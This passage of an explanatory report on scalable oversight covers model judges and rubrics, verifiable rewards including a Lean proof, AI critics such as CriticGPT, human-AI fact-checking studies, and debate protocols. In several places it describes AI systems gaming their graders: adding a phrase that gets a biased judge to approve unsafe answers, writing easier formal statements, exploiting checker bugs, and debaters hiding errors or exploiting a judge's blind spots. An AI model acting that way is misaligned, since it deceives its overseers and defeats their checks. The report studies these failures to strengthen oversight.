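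Writing a rubric for each question takes time, and developers were using model judges without rubrics years earlier. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts with a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, and the developer trains it to imitate the rewritten versions. The model then compares pairs of new answers under the same principles, and these comparisons replace human rankings of harmlessness in RLHF. Anthropic still used human ratings for helpfulness.

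Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for training on a model's judgments in this way. It suits qualities that a capable model can already recognise, such as rudeness or obvious danger. General principles work less well for expert tasks. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same criteria for every question, such as being concise and containing correct information, but these did worse than criteria written for each question. A judge model that lacks information about a drug interaction can't identify which answer about it is correct.

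Model judges supply rewards for open-ended tasks, filter training data and grade benchmarks. Small models trained on human ratings for a single task sometimes judge better. Gehrmann compared the two kinds on deciding whether an article supported its summary. The specialised model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, while no general model exceeded 0.50. A three-year-old translation scorer with 550 million parameters also beat much larger models at judging difficult English-to-Chinese translations. A few thousand expert labels may therefore be more useful for training a specialised judge than for checking a general one, at least if the task stays the same.

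General judges also have known biases. Liu, Yan and colleagues list preferences for longer answers, certain styles, and answers in a particular position. A developer can reduce the position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models, is harder to remove. Some benchmarks guard against it. *JHealthBench-L*, for example, also reports a model's rank under a second judge when the main judge has the same developer as that model. This doesn't measure the size of the bias. Even without favouritism, a judge that takes its own answers as the standard can rank better models lower, as in Dorner and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.

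### Why a shared error is worse than a frequent one

A judge's average error rate poorly predicts what happens when a model trains against that judge. Suppose judge A reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, while judge B wrongly approves only 2% of answers, all of them unsafe and containing the phrase "in line with current guidelines". Judge A still approves 90% of safe answers and 10% of unsafe ones, so a model trained against it learns to give safe answers. Judge B's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, and once the model adds the phrase to every answer, judge B approves all its unsafe answers and the 2% error rate no longer applies.

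Mahmoud and colleagues' figures fit this account. Before training, the panel judged that GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. The two percentages have different bases, but the second describes what the trained model was learning.

Adding another judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and Gehrmann's comparison of GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that leading models often make the same ones. The weak and strong judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment also made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Requiring both judges' approval would remove many of the weak judge's errors, but the weak judge will probably also accept the wrong answers that the strong judge accepts.

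Yang and colleagues describe methods with no separate judge, which reward a model for being confident or for giving the answer it reaches most often. These methods are the extreme case of the problem, because the model's own errors can determine its reward. If a model usually overlooks the interaction between warfarin and an antibiotic, its most common answer will omit it, and the reward will strengthen the mistake.

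Shared errors are also difficult to detect. If the training judge and the test judge miss the same errors, both scores rise and the model appears to improve steadily. Expert grades on a random sample would reveal the problem, but adding a model judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of expert grades needed.

### Tasks that a program can check

A verifiable reward avoids these biases because no one judges the answer. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a reward amounts to a rubric with one criterion, such as whether the answer matches the key.

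Expert tasks differ in how much of the work an automatic check can cover:

| Task | What a program can check | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Repairing software | Whether the program passes its tests | Whether the tests match the request, and whether the design is good |
| Answering a medical exam question | Whether the answer matches the key | Whether the key is right and the reasoning sound |
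| Arranging a business trip | Whether the emails went out and the bookings exist | Whether the plan suits the people travelling |
| Treating a patient or planning a lawsuit | Isolated facts, such as whether a cited case exists | Most of the judgment |

虎嗅网 gives entering invoices in an expenses system as an example of a task that is easy to check automatically, because a program can compare amounts and dates. Sending an email is harder to check, since the system may report success even when the message has gone to the wrong person or lacks its attachment.

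Even where an exact check exists, a correct result doesn't show that the reasoning was good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes work that adds rubrics to training on mathematics to penalise faulty steps that happen to reach the right answer. It also cites a study in which using exact checks for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

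### The Riemann hypothesis without a referee

Mathematics has the strictest automatic check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step.

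On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted the result, but no expert had refereed the argument. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that one of the independent checkers finished in under half an hour.

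People still had to make sure that Lean had checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short, natural-looking Lean version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since no one can prove a false statement. A statement accidentally easier than the intended one would be worse, because the checker would accept its proof. A model that writes both the statement and the proof could then earn reward without proving the intended theorem.

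For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this work long before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes writing a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.

Other statements require much more expert time. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026,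 about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's check could easily have assumed so.

The checker can be faulty too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, which raised the worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do so without being told to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers and by building some that have been formally proved sound. Two of these accepted the Riemann proof.

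Mathematicians have yet to understand the proof. Alpöge published no paper explaining it, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The checker removes the need for referees when a developer only wants a model to produce correct proofs. If the proofs should also teach people something, the developer still needs mathematicians to judge the explanations.

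### When the tests are wrong

Software tests return a clear verdict, as proof checkers do, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include. In SWE-bench Verified, for some time a leading benchmark for AI programming, models repair faults in real software and hidden tests check whether each repair works. Human reviewers had screened its 500 tasks, yet 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after an audit of 138 tasks found material problems in 59.4% of them.

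The audit found 82 faulty tasks, so 16% of the benchmark would be faulty even if every task outside the audit were sound. A bad test can reject a correct repair, for instance because it requires a function name that isn't in the instructions, or it can accept a repair that leaves the fault in place. Such tests make a benchmark a less accurate measure of how good a model is. In training, tests that reject correct repairs teach the model to guess at hidden requirements, and tests that accept failed repairs reward work that doesn't solve the problem.

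The audit also shows that automatic checks still need expert attention once written. Someone has to find the faulty tests, and a model's failure on a broken task looks much like failure on a hard one.

### Does a rubric hold only what its author knew to measure?

In VentureBeat, Al-Dahle accepts that rubrics, Constitutional AI and RLAIF meaningfully reduce the need for human evaluators. But he objects to relying on them because a model trained hard against a rubric becomes good at satisfying the rubric, which is different from being right, and because rubrics omit problems that experts sense but can't put into words.

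Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing the objection, and it supports the first half. Their trained model did better by the rubric but worse by overall judgment, even with a strong judge. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench scores can't resolve the question, because HealthBench uses physicians' rubrics and can't detect anything the physicians left out.

One reply is that rubric authors can keep learning what to measure by reading the answers a model produces during training. If they see that the model has begun to pad its answers, they can add a penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that update rubrics during training for this reason. This works for faults that someone notices, but it requires continuing work on the rubric and people who can still notice the faults.

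Experts don't have to put their judgment into words for a model to use it. A physician can write an excellent answer without being able to list everything that makes it good, and Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics improved when the model had such an answer to work from. Similarly, a lawyer can reject a contract because something seems off, and a model can then compare it with the preferred version and propose reasons, as in *CDRRM*. Both methods can turn some unspoken judgment into criteria, but only the part that a model can find in the texts. If the lawyer was uneasy because of how a particular court behaves, the comparison won't reveal that.

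In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the judges that preferred the untrained model were AI models working without a rubric, so the rubric had left out things that a model could detect. A developer could have caught the decline without hiring another physician. But many careful readers can spot padding and loose claims, and Al-Dahle is concerned with faults that only a specialist would sense. To test for those, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with practising physicians in place of the rubric-free models, and see whether the physicians object to answers that score well with both the rubric and the models.

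## Helping human evaluators with AI critiques and evidence

An AI assistant can point out possible errors in an answer, or find sources for checking it, and leave the decision to a person. A physician grading the warfarin answer might see a comment that it omits a drug interaction, along with a quotation from the drug's label. The physician can then check that one claim instead of having to think of everything that could be wrong. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about software, where confirming a bug is easier than finding one. But a wrong comment can also lead an evaluator to abandon a correct judgment, so researchers have to measure whether the help improves accuracy.

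### Sandwiching

Measuring this requires a task that evaluators do badly on their own but for which someone knows the right answers. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts judge the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book.

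Anthropic tried a simplified version in 2022, using answer keys instead of the experts. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU, or had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
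| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than both the model alone and unaided people, but worse than the experts. The people using the model also couldn't reliably tell when they were wrong. When four participants' combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. The experiment was small, and the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each task. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible on a task that no one can judge.

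Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse on the exam questions. This suggests that people's gains didn't come from cross-examining the model. They could have outscored the model by answering the questions they knew and copying its answers to the rest, which works only while they know things the model doesn't. Researchers still use the design, for example in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), where non-experts direct a model that develops software.

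### How a critic learns to find errors

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write and criticise summaries by having it imitate summaries written by people and people's criticisms of its own summaries. In the main experiment, evaluators looked for flaws in summaries either alone or with up to eight criticisms from the model, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be. Evaluators could adopt a criticism with one click and then edit it.

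Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers. Evaluators with help found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help, and took about as long. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms from evaluators with help to be valid, compared with 73% from the others, so the extra criticisms were not mostly mistakes. But the models could also recognise some poor summaries without being able to explain what was wrong, so an evaluator who relies on written criticisms won't learn about those flaws. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

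OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied RLHF to criticism of computer code:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the altered code.
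3. The contractor compares three of them with the description from step 1. The ratings cover whether each critique found the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints.
4. The researchers train a reward model on the ratings and use it for reinforcement learning.

Planting a bug means the contractor knows at least one thing a good critique should mention. Without planted bugs, contractors agreed with one another less, and the resulting critics were much worse.

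In one example, a program should open only files inside a folder called "safedir", and the code checks whether the file's path begins with that folder's name. CriticGPT commented on the faulty line, warning that a user could get around the check with a similarly named folder, such as "safedir2". When contractors reviewed code with CriticGPT's help, their review form already contained its comments. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own.

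### Real bugs and invented ones

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but it also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{score} = r + \lambda n$$

Here r is the reward model's score, n is the number of code passages the critique comments on, and λ is the bonus per passage. Suppose one critique comments on two passages and has an r of 1.0, while another comments on five and has an r of 0.7. With λ at 0.05, the short critique has the higher total, 1.10 to 0.95. With λ at 0.2, the long one does, 1.7 to 1.4. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

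On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms.

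McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some people may have accepted critiques that were wrong. Still, if about a quarter of flagged answers have a serious problem, flagging is a good way to choose which answers scarce experts should read.

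The researchers did not test whether labels made with CriticGPT's help produce a better model. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent errors, which more labels would not average out. Recursive oversight tries to address this by having models criticise the critiques.

### AI review of code at the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI reviewers on all or nearly all of the changes to their own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT, which can search the whole codebase and run programs. They want each comment to be worth the time it takes to read, so they aim to maximise

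$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the further damage from a false alarm. If a bug would waste an hour, checking takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five, the comment is worth making when p is above 23%. If the bug would waste only 12 minutes, p has to be above 88%. OpenAI uses a separate, more sensitive checker when training its coding models, because false alarms there don't take up anyone's attention.

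Engineers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. For changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent, the figure is 46%. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model and may therefore share blind spots, so Trębacz and colleagues monitor the reviewer's performance on Codex's code.

*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that after Anthropic introduced an AI reviewer, the share of its code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, though they may not have marked every mistake. A person still has to approve each change. These figures show that engineers find the comments useful, but not how many bugs the AI reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a review with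 no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

### Which cases to send to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of what to show evaluators. The Google DeepMind team asked raters recruited online to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) explains that this is a kind of sandwich, because the AI assistant checks facts better than the raters but worse than the experts.

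The assistant splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They measured the assistant's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that produced that verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3% and required people for only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same data, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. Routing again left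 the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected, which by these figures were about 125 of its 236 errors.

### Which kinds of help made raters over-rely on the AI

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters nine kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences, while a tenth group worked alone. Three of the groups show the main pattern:

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
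|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (implied by the other figures) |

Raters over-rely on an AI assistant when its mistakes make them less accurate than they would be without it. This happened when they saw the AI's overall verdict with its reasoning or its confidence. Seeing only the verdict also lowered their accuracy where the AI was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount. An on-screen warning that the information could be misleading didn't prevent over-reliance, and neither did a bonus for accurate work in a further experiment.

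Quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Search results without selected quotations made little difference. A pair of opposing AI arguments also made little difference, and these were so long that raters may have ignored them. Quotations may have helped even when the AI's verdict was wrong, because the AI had found the right source but misread it.

In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, the majority vote of raters who saw quotations was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. However, some of these raters had practised in the earlier experiments. In a later round, experienced raters without help brought the system to 90.3%, and quotations added only 0.2 points, so practice probably accounts for much of the earlier gain. Showing these raters everything, including the AI's confidence,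 lowered their individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

None of the nine kinds of help made raters faster. Routing saved time by leaving people far fewer sentences to check. The sentences dated from late 2023 and early 2024, and the assistant was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a current model would probably make fewer errors and leave people less to correct.

### When a person with help beats the AI alone

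The study's figures show what a person has to contribute. For every 1,000 low-confidence sentences, the verdicts of the AI and of one unaided rater would divide roughly as follows:

| | Rater right | Rater wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 431 | 174 |
| **AI wrong** | 243 | 152 |

The AI is right on 605 sentences and the rater on 674. Using the rater's verdicts corrects 243 of the AI's errors but replaces 174 of its correct answers with wrong ones, for a net gain of 69. The 431 sentences that both get right don't affect the gain. If the rater were wrong wherever the AI was wrong, the rater would correct none of the AI's errors, and every disagreement would make the result worse.

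Let p be the AI's accuracy, u the person's accuracy when the AI is right, and v the person's accuracy when the AI is wrong. The person's final verdicts beat the AI's only if

$$(1-p)v > p(1-u)$$

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which the person changes a correct answer to a wrong one. With quotations, raters corrected 253 errors per 1,000 sentences and made 125 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 128. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they made fewer correct answers wrong (85) but also corrected fewer errors (178), so the net gain fell to 93.

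The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 items and people correct 64% of its 50 errors, as the raters with quotations did. That is 32 corrections, so people improve on the AI only if they spoil at most 31 of the 950 correct answers, or about 3%. The raters with quotations spoiled 21%. A developer with an accurate AI therefore needs a way to find the cases where people are more reliable than the AI. The AI's confidence helps with this only if it reflects how often the AI is right.

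Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, also fits this account. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

### Can a non-expert with help replace an expert?

Recchia and colleagues tested this on questions about law, medicine (including surgery), and the invented language Lojban. In their first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with an OpenAI model whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. The discussions raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, so they would have done better by copying the model's initial answers.

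A second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time, and its explanations. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. For each wrong answer, experts had judged that at least one of these points would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth. But people with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

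Jain and colleagues' raters did better than this with quotations. They worked on cases where the AI was unsure, and they did not see its verdict. They were also checking factual claims, which a web page can often settle. Recchia's freelancers had to apply legal rules or translate into an unfamiliar language, so finding a relevant page was only part of the work.

Agreement among people who use the same assistant can also be misleading. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI critique to rate a conference paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with only one conference paper is too small to establish whether the critique caused the closer agreement, but a developer who measured quality by agreement would have preferred their ratings to the original reviewers'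 ratings.

The evidence supports using non-experts, with help, to judge the parts of an expert task that can be settled by checking a source. A rater with no medical training can confirm that a drug label warns against combining warfarin with a certain antibiotic. But it takes clinical judgment to decide whether a lower dose and an early clotting test would make the combination safe enough for a particular patient.

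A developer could test how well non-experts find errors with an AI assistant's help by having specialists plant errors in answers, as CriticGPT's contractors did in code. The test should include errors that the assistant misses, to show whether the non-experts can catch any on their own.

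## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

An evaluator who relies on one AI assistant has little protection against its confident mistakes. Debate adds a second AI system that gains by exposing them. The two systems argue against each other, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly. Jain and colleagues' raters gained little from long opposing AI arguments, but Irving and colleagues' protocol keeps each statement short:

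1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes each debater better at winning.

Only training requires the debates. Afterwards, a user can ask for an answer and skip the argument.

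Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this is so in a given setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an everyday example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the passport objection would have chosen wrongly, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing to add. The judge never hears about beaches or prices, but a skilled debater would have raised either one if it were decisive.

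### From 64 numbers to one

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie in a range. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. The judge knows what a prime is but doesn't want to test 64 numbers. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, her opponent Bob picks a half with a false count, and Alice splits that half again.

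| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Part that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 1 in 49–50, 0 in 51–52 | 49–50 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 49 is prime, 50 is not | 49 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up and that 49 is 7 × 7, so Bob wins. Whenever Alice splits a false total into parts, at least one part must also be false, so Bob can follow the error down to a single number. If Alice had told the truth, every part would have been true and Bob would have lost. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20 steps.

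### What a limited judge can decide in theory

Computer scientists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with such an algorithm, H, and ask which problems it can decide with different kinds of help:

| What the judge does | Problems it can decide | Comparable training method |
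|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | P | Imitating people's answers |
| Checks an answer from one AI | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Hears an answer and one reply | Σ₂P | A two-round game |
| Hears a debate whose length may grow polynomially with the question | PSPACE | A game with many rounds |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is one example. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The argument for debate rests on a formula:

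$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Alice can win the debate on question q if she has an opening statement x₀ such that, for any reply x₁ from Bob, she has an answer x₂, and so on until the judge accepts her case. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, so a judge who can check only simple statements could decide any of them by watching perfect debaters.

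Perfect debaters need unlimited computing power, and the judge must apply H without mistakes. The judge also needs a way to confirm evidence, because two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody shows the coin. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real training to reach all of PSPACE.

Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and, as the judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* revisits this experiment and adds consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the AI grew more capable, while debate did not. But debate was barely more accurate than combining the same judge's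 verdicts on many random sets of pixels. The opponent seems to have limited how far an AI could exploit the judge, which is useful but much less than the theory predicts.

### How much of a debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures a judge's workload by Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that the judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of a correct verdict.

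Their main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has s elementary steps, each combining two earlier values, the judge has to read at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a million steps, that is about 23. Twenty of them tell the judge which step Bob means, and the other three are the step's result and its two inputs. The judge therefore makes one simple judgment about a computation that would take far too long to read.

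Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to the judge's own work to prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They put this at around 20 bits for a million-bit question. The judge can't do much better, because a verdict that depends on every bit of an n-bit question requires at least log₂ n queries. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three queries.

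This would almost remove the shortage of judging time. But Alice still has to write out a million steps, and Bob has to know which one is wrong. The theorem also assumes debaters of unlimited ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds without that assumption, and what happens when the judge has to supply human values as well as check a calculation.

### Errors that the honest debater can't find

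In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a serious obstacle to debate, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can easily make an argument that must contain an error but that an equally capable opponent can't refute without an impractical amount of work. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 99 smaller claims that must all be true. Bob knows that at least one is false but not which. If only one is false, a random guess has a one in 99 chance of finding it. If Alice defends each disputed claim in the same way, Bob's chance of guessing right three rounds in a row is about one in 970,000, so the judge will almost always see him attack a true statement and lose.

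Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023 for debaters with limited computing power and a judge who does less work than they do. This method avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments but covers fewer kinds of question. The same researchers extended the range in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. This protocol works when small errors in the parts don't change the overall conclusion, and the researchers prove that it works on average over many questions, not on every one.

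Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) strengthen that guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. After Alice divides a claim into parts, Bob can either dispute one part or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he shows this, Alice loses. In the paper's example, an AI agent's statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

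Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If the majority doesn't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rule lets Bob reject that argument as too fragile.

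Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number called ρ, which is about 4 when Alice claims two thirds of the papers. If every division has a sensitivity of at most ρ, and a debate has d rounds of division before the judge rules on one small claim, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^d}$$

With three rounds, the chance is one in 64, compared with one in 970,000 in the earlier example. Bob would need about 190 debates in the worst case, each ending in one human judgment, to have a 95% chance of catching the lie. Cross-examination needed only one debate because Bob already knew where the error was.

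They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such a question if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers but no knowledge of how they reach them. The number of judgments must then grow in proportion to ρᵈ. Some expert arguments inherently have a high ρ. A long proof fails if any step is wrong, so Alice would need a more robust way to defend it.

These protocols remain largely untested. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), experiments with language models have used debates close to the 2018 design.

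### When the judge has blind spots

Most of this theory treats the judge's answers as correct. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that systematic mistakes by judges could let dishonest debaters win. A low error rate gives little protection. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of possible questions, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 200. If the mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 200.

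A UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes making debaters win by a margin of safety. One debater may overrule the judge on a small share of questions, and the other wins only with an argument that still holds up. It is hard to set that share because the judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters ask mostly strange questions from that 1%. The post suggests that teams with more expertise and time could estimate the error rate for some questions, but this again requires experts.

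Voudouris, Witte and Akata recommend diverse juries. If five jurors had independent blind spots, each covering 1% of questions, the chance that a majority would be wrong on at least one of 200 questions would be about 0.2%. If all five had the same blind spots, the chance would be 87%. Either way, each debate would need five judges instead of one.

Human judges have weaknesses that debaters could exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Tricks such as padding, jargon and logical fallacies moved verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The effect was clear only when the researchers pooled the results for four kinds of trick. They had also kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so less carefully chosen tricks might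 work less well. Judges were also more accurate when the side telling the truth spoke first.

### Judges who couldn't see the text

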